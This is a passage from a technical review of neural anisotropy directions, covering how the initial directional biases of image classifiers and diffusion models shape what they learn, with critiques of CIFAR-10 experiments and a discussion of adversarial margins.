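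At σ = 3, later directions also needed more training images, although ResNet-18 eventually learned every direction tested. The group's explanation is that a network first fits patterns along the directions it learns most easily, and accidental patterns there may be enough to fit a small training set but not a large one.

The linear pooling model gives a rough estimate of how many training images a network needs to learn v as fast as a noise direction it prefers. On average, the model's response along a frequency initially grows in proportion to the eigenvalue times the average of the label-multiplied images along that frequency. This average is 1 along v and typically 3/√N along a noise direction, where N is the number of training images. With 10,000 images, the noise average is 0.03, so the response along a preferred noise direction initially grows as fast as the response along v if its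 eigenvalue is about 33 times larger. If its eigenvalue is 100 times larger, it takes about 90,000 images for the two to grow equally fast. A real network would probably need more, because it has many preferred directions whose accidental patterns add up.

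## Whether the initial bias persists through training

Neural anisotropy directions come from networks with random weights, which training then changes. The ranking from untrained networks still predicted which datasets D(v) the trained networks would learn. This may be because training changes the weights so little that a network keeps its initial properties, or because the weights change a lot but the network's sensitivity changes mainly in directions where it was already strong.

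### The kernel account

The 2021 method described earlier derives NADs from the neural tangent kernel of a linearised network, which approximates the real network near its starting weights. The kernel measures how much a weight update that raises one image's score also raises another's. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Hongler and Gabriel showed that this kernel stays constant during training when the layers are infinitely wide. Because the kernel determines the initial bias, that bias persists completely in this limit.

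Each eigenfunction φⱼ of a kernel assigns a score to every image and has an eigenvalue λⱼ. When trained with squared error and very small gradient steps, the linearised network reduces its error along φⱼ at a rate proportional to λⱼ, so it learns the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first.

An eigenfunction is a function of images, whereas a NAD is a direction in image space. To compare them, we turn a direction u into the linear function uᵀx. If wⱼ is the share of this function's squared size that lies along φⱼ, its alignment with the kernel is

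α(u) = Σⱼ wⱼλⱼ.

The kernel version of the NADs ranks linear functions by this weighted average. When a linear function is an eigenfunction, the average is its eigenvalue. Otherwise, the linearised network can learn part of the function much more slowly than the average suggests. For example, a function with half its squared size at an eigenvalue of 1 and half at 0.01 has an alignment of 0.505, but the network learns the second half a hundred times more slowly than the first.

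Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2021) tested whether this order of difficulty carries over to ordinary networks. They labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of one eigenfunction at a time, regardless of what the images show. Both the networks and their linearised versions were less accurate on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues. ResNet-18 also needed more updates to fit these eigenfunctions, and its weights moved farther from their initial values.

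The linearised versions were more accurate than the real networks on these eigenfunction labels, but less accurate on data separable along NADs. When the labels separated the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, some networks were much more accurate than their linearised versions, but mostly on larger training sets. On smaller sets, the weights stayed closer to their starting values, where the linear approximation is better.

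The approximation fails because the kernel of a real network changes during training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a LeNet to predict the 500th eigenfunction of its initial kernel, then compared how well the first 1,000 eigenfunctions aligned with the kernel before and after training. Alignment grew for all of them because the weight gradients became larger, but it grew far more for the target than for the others. The others kept roughly the same alignment relative to each other, so most of the initial ranking persisted.

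This change speeds up training, but it can lower test accuracy. In another experiment, the group trained ResNet-18 on the 400th eigenfunction and built two linearised networks, one with the initial kernel and one with the kernel after training. The network with the trained kernel fitted the training labels much faster, but its test accuracy was well below the other's and about as low as ResNet-18's. A few epochs of training were enough to cause this drop. On the ordinary two-class labels, the same kind of change improved test accuracy for some models.

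Something similar may happen on D(v) when v is a disfavoured direction. The kernel adapts to the training labels, so if the network fits those labels using noise before it learns v, the kernel adapts to the noise.

### Circles in a high-dimensional space

The concentric-circles test of Movahedi and colleagues gives a non-linear example of the same bias. The circles lie in a plane spanned by two perpendicular directions, u₁ and u₂, with Gaussian noise in all the other directions. ResNet-18 seldom passes the test when the plane is random.

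To find out what makes a plane favourable, they built two datasets. A direction v is strong if vᵀGv is large. Both datasets share a strong direction u₁, while u₂ is strong in one and weak in the other. ResNet-18 found the circular boundary when both directions were strong, whatever its starting weights and batch order, but failed when u₂ was weak.

One strong direction isn't enough because a classifier needs both coordinates to separate the circles. If the radii are 1 and 2, all the points on the inner circle and a third of those on the outer circle have projections onto u₁ between −1 and 1, so a classifier that uses only u₁ can't exceed 83 per cent accuracy. According to Movahedi and colleagues, ResNet-18 still reduces its training error by fitting noise along other strong directions.

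### How the gradient covariance starts to change

Movahedi and colleagues track the input gradient covariance G through training, whereas the kernel describes gradients with respect to weights. They average over networks with different starting weights and batches, and call the rate of change of G the average geometry evolution, Δ.

A small model shows what determines Δ. Let f(x) = θᵀPx, where P is a fixed matrix and the weights θ start out independent with mean zero and variance σ_θ². The three-pixel network with averaging from the section on padding has this form. Its input gradient is w = Pᵀθ, so G = σ_θ²PᵀP. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, gradient descent changes w at the rate

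PᵀP(b − Sw).

Here S is the sum of xxᵀ over the training images, which is the data covariance up to scale when the data have mean zero, and b is the sum of the images multiplied by their labels. To get Δ, we multiply this rate by wᵀ, add the transpose, and average over the starting weights. The term with b disappears because w is zero on average, which leaves

Δ = −(2/σ_θ²) GSG.

One factor of G comes from the update, which can change w only through P, and the other comes from the gradient that existed before the update. In the three-pixel network, G has eigenvalues in the ratio 3 : 1 : 0, so if the data variance is equal in every direction, the two factors together make the first changes in the ratio 9 : 1 : 0.

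The two main theorems of Movahedi and colleagues establish the same pattern for networks in which every layer trains, again under squared error:

- For a ReLU MLP with one hidden layer, Δ becomes proportional to S as the layer width and the number of pixels grow.
- For a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and global average pooling, Δ becomes proportional to GSG as the number of channels grows.

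The MLP result fits the same formula because its G is a multiple of the identity matrix and drops out. The proof for convolutional networks contains the diagonal-matrix mistake described in the section on padding, but the result holds without that step.

The theorems of Movahedi and colleagues use the absolute value of the correlation. In both proofs the correlation is negative, as it is in the small model, so G at first shrinks along the directions of GSG, although the paper describes the geometry as moving towards S or GSG. This happens because random weights produce random scores, and training with squared error first pushes these towards zero, fastest where the data vary most and the network is most sensitive. The labels play no part in this, and the paper proves that Δ is independent of them at initialization for any network with a zero-mean Gaussian readout and squared error.

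The effect of learning the labels appears a little later. After a short time t, the small model has added tPᵀPb to its input gradient, which adds t²GbbᵀG/σ_θ⁴ to the gradient covariance. On D(v), b points mostly along v once the training set is large. If v is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the covariance added along v is proportional to λ², so a direction with a hundredth of the eigenvalue gains 10,000 times less in the same time. Low initial sensitivity to a direction therefore slows both the initial shrinkage and the growth of the useful response.

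### The geometric invariance hypothesis

Movahedi and colleagues conjecture from the two theorems that Δ is close to a multiple of GSG at initialization for any architecture. Their second conjecture, the geometric invariance hypothesis, is that throughout training the geometry changes only within the strong directions of GSG and stays nearly constant in directions where G is weak.

On photographs, the correlation between the current geometry and GSG rises early in training, which supports the first conjecture. The test of the second conjecture used randomly labeled synthetic images from two Gaussian distributions. In the matched distribution, the covariance of the images equals G, so the images vary most in the directions where the network is most sensitive. The reversed distribution has the same eigenvectors but assigns the eigenvalues in reverse order. For LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision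 transformer, G changed very little during training on the reversed data and much more on the matched data.

Random labels carry no pattern that could favour one dataset, so the difference must come from how the variation in the images lines up with G. The measurement, one minus the correlation between G in successive epochs, indicates how much the geometry changes but not in which directions. A matrix with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01 shows what GSG predicts:

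| Eigenvalue of G | Predicted change, matched data | Predicted change, reversed data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

The largest predicted change is a hundredth as large on the reversed data as on the matched data, which agrees with the experiment. This change is still along the strongest direction, although the images hardly vary there. The slowdown supports the formula, but a direct test of the hypothesis would also measure the change along each eigenvector.

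Long training can weaken the effect of the initial bias. When Movahedi and colleagues increased the number of images from 10,000 to 100,000, ResNet-18 fit the reversed data increasingly well. More images at a fixed batch size also mean more updates, so the group suspected that the weights had moved far enough from the initial bias to overcome it. They repeated the experiment with larger batches to keep the number of updates constant, and ResNet-18 again had difficulty fitting the reversed data.

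How far the weights moved had less effect on test accuracy. The images in this experiment were Gaussian noise with a separately scaled component along one eigenvector u of G, and the label depended on that component through a linear, quadratic or sine rule. The MLP did about equally well for every u, while the accuracy of LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer rose with the eigenvalue of u.

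ResNet-18 kept this order at learning rates from 0.001 to 1, even though it fitted all its training images every time. LeNet also kept its order when it had about 50,000 training images and as many weights, so the bias is not limited to networks with far more weights than data.

The word "invariance" is exact only for directions with a zero eigenvalue. If vᵀGv = 0, nearly every choice of weights gives a network that ignores v. Because the output changes continuously with the weights, the remaining choices ignore v too, so training cannot make the network respond to v. A small positive eigenvalue does not rule this out. Movahedi and colleagues therefore say that real networks differ by degree, with changes getting smaller as a direction gets weaker.

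The theory also covers only the start of training in shallow networks with squared error, while the experiments use deep networks with cross-entropy. The measurements of how G changes come from networks without normalisation layers, so it is unclear how closely the geometry of a standard ResNet-18 or vision transformer follows GSG.

### A simple feature in a disfavoured direction

Many researchers argue that neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that they learn simple functions before complicated ones. To test this claim against the directional bias, Movahedi and colleagues gave each image two features, either of which is enough to determine the class:

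x = εyu₁ + z + w.

The first term is the linear feature from D(v), now along u₁. The second term, z, lies on a circle in the plane of u₂ and u₃, with a radius that depends on the class. The noise w is perpendicular to all three directions. The group kept u₂ and u₃ among the strong eigenvectors of G and moved u₁ down the ranking.

When u₁ was strong, the networks relied entirely on the linear feature. They scored perfectly on it and no better than chance on the circles, as simplicity bias predicts. As u₁ became weaker, the networks with a directional bias gradually switched to the circles, although a circular boundary is more complicated than a flat one.

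The result limits the claim that networks prefer simple features but does not refute it. A network seems to favor the simpler of two features when it is about equally sensitive to both, but it can learn the more complicated one instead when it is much less sensitive to the simpler one. Defining simple features as those the architecture learns early would save the general claim, but no one could then use it to make predictions without first measuring which features the architecture learns early.

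The exact point at which a network switches presumably depends on ε and the two radii, so it is not a general threshold. A larger ε makes the linear feature easier to detect in a weak direction, and a larger difference between the radii makes the circles easier to detect.

### Why diffusion models prefer weak directions

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026) found in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* that the initial geometry of such a model also predicts what it will learn. Unlike classifiers, diffusion models learn directions with small eigenvalues better.

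The network in a diffusion model receives an image x with added noise sn, where n is standard Gaussian noise and s is the noise level. It is trained to output −n/s. Its best possible output is the score, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images. The output has one number per pixel, so Floros and colleagues define the geometry as the average outer product of the output with itself. For classifiers, G uses input gradients instead.

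They call the resulting ranking the score anisotropy directions. To test it, they trained models on 16 by 16 images that vary along only one direction v, then compared the generated images with new ones from the training distribution. Both a U-Net, which is convolutional, and DiT, a transformer, did best along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. The U-Net's largest eigenvalues corresponded to low frequencies, so it did worst on low-frequency images, contrary to the usual expectation that networks learn low frequencies more easily.

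The difference comes from what each network has to do along v. A classifier must change its output when the image moves along v, because the classes differ in that direction. For a diffusion model, v is the direction in which real images vary, so moving along it turns one plausible image into another, and the log density should change slowly. Any deviation perpendicular to v is noise, and the model's output has to be large to remove it.

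For data with variance 1 along v, the average squared output of the ideal model is 1/(1 + s²) along v and 1/s² along every perpendicular direction. At s = 0.1 these values are 0.99 and 100. An untrained network whose output is weakest along v therefore starts closer to the ideal model's pattern.

Floros and colleagues use Markov's inequality here, much as the 2020 paper on NADs did for classifiers. A small eigenvalue implies that few random networks have a large output along v. This bound identifies promising directions, while for classifiers it could only identify directions that were likely to be hard. It doesn't prove that training succeeds, and the argument assumes that an untrained network's output behaves roughly like the gradient of a log density.

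A theorem about linear models suggests a second reason, which depends on the randomness of training. The model multiplies its input by a trained matrix and then by a fixed matrix Φ. The signal in the data lies along v, an eigenvector of ΦΦᵀ with eigenvalue λ. Without randomness, gradient descent converges at the same rate for every v except the weakest (the one with the smallest λ), for which it is faster. The model has to remove noise in all directions, so the weakest direction usually limits the rate. When the signal lies along that direction, it speeds up convergence there.

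In stochastic training, an error remains even when the weights are ideal. The input perpendicular to v contains only noise, and the ideal model predicts that noise exactly. Along v, data and noise mix, and no model can separate them perfectly. This error passes back through Φ and makes the weights fluctuate, and the variance of the updates is proportional to λ. Solutions are therefore less stable when the data lie along strong directions. In a five-dimensional simulation, four of the five directions gave similar results early in training, and random fluctuations dominated later.

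Both explanations account for the reversal in diffusion models, but they don't provide a common theory for diffusion models and classifiers. Floros and colleagues say the two setups are not directly comparable and leave the contrast to future work.

Particular layers also affect the geometry of diffusion models. The standard U-Net resizes its feature maps with nearest-neighbour resampling. Even with symmetric starting weights and a single bright point at the centre of the input, the network produced an asymmetric output. Replacing nearest-neighbour with area resampling changed the strongest eigenvector.

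The U-Net also did better on images whose variation was confined to a small area, especially near the border. Floros and colleagues suspect padding but did not isolate its effect. The reversed order makes this plausible, because these models do better on weak parts of the output, and zero padding would weaken the output near the border. A 3 by 3 filter covers fewer real values there, as in the earlier example with an image of ones. If those values are equally large on average, the squared output of a random filter is a third lower at the edge and 56 per cent lower in the corner.

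The effect extends beyond single directions. Floros and colleagues rotated the images of MNIST (handwritten digits), CelebA-HQ (faces) and CIFAR-10 in pixel space so that their strongest variations fell on the weakest directions of the U-Net. The rotation loses no information, because its inverse turns the generated images back into ordinary ones. On all three datasets, the rotation brought the distribution of generated images closer to the real one.

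Without the rotation, many of the generated MNIST images contained no digit. When the group rotated the data onto the strongest directions instead, the model generated too many images of the digit 1, but scored about the same on one distance measure as it did without rotation. The models and images were small. The distances also compare whole distributions, so they may not reflect how realistic a single image looks.

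## Tests on natural images

Photographs are harder to analyse than the synthetic datasets, because many features, spread over many directions, help to identify the subject. Three papers test whether directional bias affects what networks learn from photographs. All three use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The papers share an author, so they are not independent replications.

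### Carriers along ranked directions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues altered every training image so that its projections onto a few chosen NADs encoded its class. This added signal, which they call a carrier, gave ResNet-18 an easy way to classify the training images without using the content of the photographs. The test images had no carrier, so the network could classify them only by what the photographs show.

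One direction can mark two classes, one with a projection of +ε and the other with −ε, so ten classes need five directions. Each NAD describes a single-channel image, so applying two consecutive NADs to each of the three colour channels gives six directions, which is enough. The group set ε to 0.05. Along a wave, a signal of this size changes each pixel by no more than 0.0022. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

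Accuracy on the clean test images was very low when the carrier was on the first NADs and close to normal when it was on the last. The group tentatively suggests that a network learns the solution that separates the training images using the earliest possible NADs. It would then learn the features of the photographs that come before the carrier in the ranking and ignore those that come after it.

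A simpler explanation is that the network learns early carriers faster, just as it learned the synthetic data faster along early NADs. Once the network can classify every training image by its carrier, little error remains to make it learn anything else. A late carrier takes longer to learn, which gives the network more time to learn from the photographs. This explanation depends only on how fast the network learns the carrier relative to the photographs' features, and it doesn't require those features to follow the NAD order.

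One could distinguish the two explanations by training a network with a carrier at, say, rank 300 and then deleting everything after rank 300 from the clean test images. The network's accuracy would not change if it had ignored the later directions, but would probably fall if it had learned whatever it could before it began to rely on the carrier.

Another difficulty is that the group replaced the training images' own content along the chosen directions with the carrier, while the test images kept theirs. Suppose the carrier lies along the constant direction of one colour channel. A test image whose mean brightness in that channel differs from the average by 0.1 has a projection of 3.2 relative to the average image, which is 64 times the size of the carrier. A network that had learned to respond to the carrier could misclassify this image even if it had also learned useful features of photographs.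 The problem is worst for directions along which photographs vary strongly, including the low frequencies that many networks prefer. Setting the carrier coordinates of the test images to zero would remove the problem.

The group also states that the carrier alone makes the ten classes linearly separable. But the published formula sets only the coordinate for the image's own pair of classes, and separability is guaranteed only if the other four coordinates are set to zero.

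### Reversing the order of the directions

In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rewrote all the CIFAR-10 images, for both training and testing, so that the content along the first NAD moved to the last, the content along the second moved to the second last, and so on. If U is the matrix whose columns are the NADs, the new image is

x′ = U flip(Uᵀx),

where flip reverses the order of a list. This is a rotation of the image space, and applying it twice restores the originals, so no information is lost.

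The group trained several convolutional networks with the same settings on the original and the flipped images. Training error was close to zero on both, but test accuracy was much lower on the flipped images. They conclude that networks overfit when their bias does not match the data, and that years of architecture design have produced biases that suit standard image datasets.

The flip changes more than the ranks of the features, however. The earlier row of eight pixels averaged in pairs shows what else it does. There the waves rank from the constant down to the fastest wave. Flipping them, with each cosine placed before the sine of the same frequency, has this effect on an edge and on the same edge moved one pixel to the right:

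| Original image | Flipped image |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.21, −0.5, 0.5, 0.21, −0.21, −0.5, 0.5, −1.21 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.21, −1.21, 0.5, −0.5, −0.21, 0.21, 0.5, −0.5 |

The edge is no longer in one place in the row, and the second flipped image is not a shifted copy of the first. Convolution works well when neighbouring pixels are related and an object looks the same wherever it appears. The flip destroys both properties. One would therefore expect almost any rotation that scrambles the pixels to lower accuracy, regardless of how it affects the NAD order.

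The paper reports no control rotation. The simplest control would be a random rotation, which also scrambles the image but spreads its content roughly evenly across the ranked directions. The experiment would suggest that the order of the directions matters only if the flip lowered accuracy more than a random rotation did.

Another control would be to apply ResNet-18's flip to a different network, a convolutional one with circular padding, a full readout and no pooling. This network starts out equally sensitive to all directions, but its kernels still cover only neighbouring pixels. If the flip lowered its accuracy too, the cause could not be a mismatch with its initial directional bias.

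Multiplying the pixels by +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern also reverses the frequencies, but without scrambling the image. It swaps the constant component with the checkerboard, and low frequencies with high ones. Every pixel stays in place, and when an object moves by one pixel, its pattern still moves by one pixel, apart from a change of sign. A large drop in accuracy on these images would be better evidence of directional bias than the flip provides, at least for networks that prefer low frequencies.

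Scrambling does not always hurt performance. The convolutional diffusion model of Floros and colleagues did better on images rotated onto its weak directions. But generating images is a different task from classifying them, so the result does not establish how much scrambling hurts a classifier.

### Labels that depend on one direction

Movahedi and colleagues left the photographs as they were and changed the labels. They chose a direction u and labelled each CIFAR-10 image by its projection onto u, using one of three rules:

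- The linear rule gives the sign of xᵀu + b, so the classes lie on either side of a flat boundary.
- The quadratic rule gives the sign of (xᵀu)² + b, which separates images with large projections of either sign from those with small ones.
- The sinusoidal rule gives the sign of sin(xᵀu) + b, computed from normalised images, so the label can change several times along u.

The constant b shifts the boundary. Each direction u was an eigenvector of GSG, the matrix product used in the geometric invariance hypothesis, where G is the gradient covariance and S is the data covariance. LeNet, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer all reached 100 per cent training accuracy, but their test accuracy fell as the eigenvalue of u decreased. It fell more sharply for more complicated rules, which the group attributes to simplicity bias.

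This experiment keeps the spatial structure of the photographs, but it does not separate the architecture's directional bias from the variation in the images. A direction can rank low in GSG because the network is insensitive to it or because photographs vary little along it.

The second case matters because the group added noise when it computed the labels. The noise had 0.2 times the variance of the colour channel and was equally strong in every direction, so it could overwhelm the photographs' own variation in directions where they vary little. For a linear rule that splits the images evenly, and with Gaussian projections, the best possible accuracy on equally noisy test labels is

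1 − arctan(√(0.2/r)) / π,

where r is the variance of the images along u relative to the average over all directions.

| Relative variance r | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98.6% |
| 1 | 86.6% |
| 0.01 | 57.0% |

No network, however unbiased, could exceed these limits. Photographs vary mostly along a small share of directions, so r is probably small for many of the others. Some of the decline in accuracy may therefore come from the labels. Results for an MLP would show how much, but the experiment on photographs did not include an MLP.

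The group's version with Gaussian images largely avoids this problem, and in it the MLP did about equally well in every direction. Although this version uses no photographs, it is still the better evidence that architecture affects which labels a network can learn.

### Removing features and images

If a network makes little use of directions in which G is weak, removing them from the data should reduce its accuracy only slightly. Movahedi and colleagues tested this on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against everything else. They looked for directions in which the images vary a lot but G is weak, removed them from the training and test images, and trained new networks. For comparison, they instead removed random directions that accounted for no more of the variance. LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer all lost less accuracy with the directions chosen using G than with the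 random ones.

This experiment uses the real classes, so it is closer to ordinary image recognition than the experiment with artificial labels. But random directions are a weak baseline. Each looks like static, so removing an image's component along many of them leaves a noisy picture. Directions chosen from G and S may have a regular pattern, and removing them may leave a picture that is easier for a convolutional network to use. A fairer baseline would be randomly chosen waves that account for the same variance.

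The group also used G to choose which training images to keep. It scored each image by

(x/‖x‖)ᵀ G (x/‖x‖),

which is high when most of the image lies along directions to which the untrained network is sensitive. It then removed the images with the lowest scores and trained on the rest, this time with all ten classes. The table compares the average test accuracy over five runs with the accuracy after removing the same number of images at random.

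| Images removed | LeNet, random | LeNet, by score | ResNet-18, random | ResNet-18, by score | Transformer, random | Transformer, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 62.0% | 62.9% |
| 30% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 75.8% | 77.0% | 57.5% | 58.4% |
| 50% | 56.6% | 58.5% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 51.5% | 52.2% |
| 70% | 52.4% | 53.5% | 65.1% | 66.2% | 45.5% | 46.5% |
| 90% | 45.1% | 45.9% | 52.4% | 54.4% | 35.6% | 36.2% |

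Choosing training images by score did better than choosing them at random in all 27 comparisons, across three networks and nine removal levels. The gain was never much more than two percentage points. For ResNet-18, interpolating between the random results suggests that half the training set chosen by score works about as well as 57 per cent chosen at random.

The consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the gain may not depend on the particular architecture. An image with large smooth areas would score well with any network that prefers low frequencies, and such images may be better training examples. Scoring one network's training images with another network's G would test this. Movahedi and colleagues also point out that the score does not measure whether an image's strong features help to tell the classes apart, or whether removing the image loses a rare feature.

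### Photographs against a synthetic channel

A dataset is underspecified when several solutions classify it equally well. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) built such datasets to find out which solution a network learns. They grouped CIFAR-10's ten categories into two classes, the first five and the last five, and added a fourth channel to the three colour channels. The fourth channel contained a synthetic image from D(v) with the same label as the photograph, where v was one of the network's NADs.

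A network could therefore use the photograph, the synthetic channel or both. Changing v alters neither the photograph nor the amount of information in the fourth channel. This design avoids the scrambling in the flip experiment and the replaced content in the carrier experiment.

The MLP always used the synthetic channel, where a flat boundary separates the classes. LeNet and ResNet-18 did the same when v was among the first few NADs. When v was a late NAD, they used only the photographs, even though this solution was more complicated and gave lower test accuracy. The change was abrupt, and neither network seemed able to combine the two sources.

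Training may stall here for the same reason as with the carriers. The group leaves explaining the abrupt change for future work.

The same paper includes an experiment with two synthetic channels and no photographs. The classes were twice as far apart in the first channel as in the second (ε = 1 and ε = 0.5). For many pairs of directions, ResNet-18 used only the channel whose direction ranked earlier among its NADs. LeNet also tended to favour the earlier direction, even when the classes were closer together along it. The MLP classified every version perfectly and relied more on the channel with the wider gap. The two channels have the same form, so this experiment supports the ranking without the complications of comparing a photograph with noise.

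In the experiment with photographs, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues set the noise level σ to 3 for ResNet-18 and the MLP but to 1 for LeNet, and chose these values to produce a clear switch between the two sources. The rank at which a network switches therefore depends partly on σ, and it isn't comparable between LeNet and ResNet-18.

At σ = 3, ResNet-18 also has trouble with late NADs when trained on the synthetic data alone. Its use of the photographs may therefore reflect this difficulty more than a preference between two equally learnable features. The MLP's success shows that the fourth channel contained enough information, so the difficulty depends on the architecture.

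This is the most direct evidence that directional bias can determine whether a network learns from photographs or from something else. But the experiment changed only the synthetic feature's position in the ranking, so it does not show that a network learns the photographs' own features, such as outlines or textures, in the order of its NADs.

### Larger images and newer architectures

CIFAR-10 images are tiny by current standards, and the only transformer in these tests was small and used settings designed for small datasets. The networks Movahedi and colleagues tested on photographs also lacked their usual normalisation layers. The group attributes the small scale mainly to a lack of computing resources and makes no claims about large datasets or foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

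Estimating all the NADs for a large image takes a lot of computation, but a test like the one with the fourth channel needs only a few directions of known strength. Experimenters can estimate the sensitivity to a direction v by moving an image a short way forward and backward along v and comparing the two scores. This takes two scores per random network, whatever the size of the image. They could therefore measure a modern network's sensitivity to a few hundred waves and place the synthetic feature along strong and weak ones. This would not give the full ranking, but it could show whether the switch between sources also occurs with larger photographs.

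## What the preferred directions imply about adversarial perturbations

Neural anisotropy directions seem to offer a simple account of adversarial perturbations. A network that reacts more strongly to some patterns of pixels than to others should be easiest to fool with the patterns it reacts to most. The argument has four steps:

1. The input gradients of an untrained network concentrate in its preferred directions.
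2. A small change to the image therefore alters the output most when it lies along those directions.
3. Training preserves this concentration.
4. Adversarial perturbations of the trained network should then lie mostly along the preferred directions.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues make only part of this argument. In their broader impact statement, they only suggest that attackers could exploit NADs to build stronger attacks. Their experiments measure accuracy and training speed, not how large a perturbation must be to change the network's prediction.

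### From average sensitivity to an attack on one network

The first step is true almost by definition for an architecture with a strong directional bias, because the 2020 method ranks directions by the eigenvalues of the gradient covariance G.

When a small perturbation of length r is made along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the squared change in the score averages r²λ. If one eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller than another, a perturbation along the weaker direction must be √10,000, or 100, times longer to have the same average effect. The longer perturbation could be obvious even when the shorter one is too faint to notice.

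These averages are over many random networks, but an attacker targets a single network, which has one gradient at each image. The expected squared component of that gradient along each direction equals the direction's eigenvalue, so many weak directions can together make up a sizeable share of the gradient's expected squared length. For example, if 24 directions have an eigenvalue of 1 and 1,000 have an eigenvalue of 0.01, the weak directions account for 29 per cent of it.

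The eigenvalues of G don't show whether a network is easy to fool. Multiplying all the readout weights by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100 but doesn't move the decision boundary. To first order, the distance from an image to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the gradient, and G describes only the gradient.

Many attacks limit the largest change to any pixel instead of the total length of the perturbation. The best small step then changes every pixel by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is a wave with one cycle across 32 pixels, this step is a square wave, with 81 per cent of its squared length in the original wave and the rest at higher frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) note in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that attacks they tried to confine to low frequencies also spread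 to higher ones.

### Sensitivity after training

The third step is the weakest, because training changes a network's eigenvalues. The evidence for the geometric invariance hypothesis suggests that training changes G less in directions where G starts out weak. But Movahedi and colleagues found that even an MLP, which is equally sensitive to all directions at first, soon develops a geometry that correlates with the covariance of its training images.

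With enough training images, ResNet-18 learns the synthetic distribution D(v) even when v is its last NAD. Moving an image by 2 along v, from ε = 1 to −1, produces an equally typical image of the other class, so an accurate network must change its prediction. Moving the image by 2 along the first NAD only changes noise with a standard deviation of 3, and the prediction nearly always stays the same. Over this distance, the trained network is therefore more sensitive to its last NAD than to its first, the reverse of the order at initialization.

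The initial ranking is therefore a better guide to how easily a network learns a direction than to how strongly it responds to that direction after learning it.

### Too much sensitivity and too much invariance

A classifier is too sensitive to a change in an image if its answer changes although the true class does not, as happens with an adversarial perturbation. It can also be too invariant, giving the same answer even though the true class has changed.

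A network that fails to learn D(v) is too invariant to v. Moving an image along v from one class to the other usually leaves the network's answer unchanged. This failure in a disfavoured direction is not evidence that tiny changes along preferred directions would fool the network.

The failing network responds to irrelevant noise. If its accuracy is near chance, it assigns different labels to the two images in about half of all pairs of new images from the same class. But at σ = 3, two such images are typically √(2 × 9 × 1,023) ≈ 136 apart, so we can't infer from the different labels what a perturbation of length 1 would do.

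### How memorisation can look robust

A classifier's margin at an image is the distance from that image to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. On D(v) with ε = 1, the correct rule classifies each image by the sign of its projection onto v and has a margin of exactly 1 at every image.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest training image, is a simple example of a rule that memorises. A given training image is about 126 away from the closest of the roughly 5,000 training images of the opposite class, so the boundary is halfway between them, at about 63.

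| Rule | Accuracy on new images | Margin on training images | Typical margin on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the projection onto v | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Label of the nearest training image | about 50% | about 63 | about 1 |

The nearest-neighbour rule has learned nothing useful about v, because the signal adds only 4 to a squared distance of about 18,400 between images of opposite classes. Yet on the training images it appears about 60 times more robust than the correct rule. Perturbations of length 2 would be enough to flip all of the correct rule's answers on those images, but none of the nearest-neighbour rule's.

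Such a test would also count excessive invariance as robustness. For example, moving a training image by 2 along v turns it into a valid image of the other class, but the nearest-neighbour rule keeps the old label.

The advantage disappears on new images. A new image is almost equally far from its nearest neighbours in the two classes, and a step of about 1 is typically enough to change which is closer. Margins are therefore informative only when they are considered alongside accuracy and measured on images the network did not train on.

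A convolutional network that memorises need not behave like this classifier, and its boundary could also pass very close to the training images. The example shows that poor generalisation along v does not determine whether the margin is large or small.

### Margins along useful and useless directions

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* measured margins directly with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. The paper restricted the search to chosen sets of directions.

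In the synthetic experiment, images have 100 dimensions and the classes differ along one random direction. The group trained an MLP with ten hidden layers and, for comparison, logistic regression. The table gives the median margins.

| Search confined to | MLP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All 99 perpendicular directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| Three random perpendicular directions | 102 | 193 |

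(The published formula puts the classes at ±5, which would give a margin of 5 along the separating direction. The logistic regression results fit classes at ±2.5.)

Both classifiers are most sensitive to the direction that separates the classes. They are also somewhat sensitive to the other directions, because a finite training set always leaves some weight on the noise. An MLP has no preferred directions before training, so here the data alone determine which directions have small margins.

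For image datasets, the group measured margins within bands of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents an image as a sum of cosine waves. LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-50 on ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 had much more even margins across frequencies.

To test whether the data or the architecture causes these patterns, the group reversed the order of the DCT frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins also reversed, though not exactly. If the architecture alone determined which frequencies the networks were sensitive to, those frequencies would have stayed the same.

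This reversal scrambles images much less than the flip of NADs in the section on natural images. In a row of pixels, it replaces each cosine with a sine that has half a cycle more across the row, then changes the sign of every other pixel. Edges stay roughly in place, so the experiment resembles the checkerboard control suggested in that section. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about two percentage points at most, which suggests that convolutional networks can use class information almost as well at high frequencies as at low ones.

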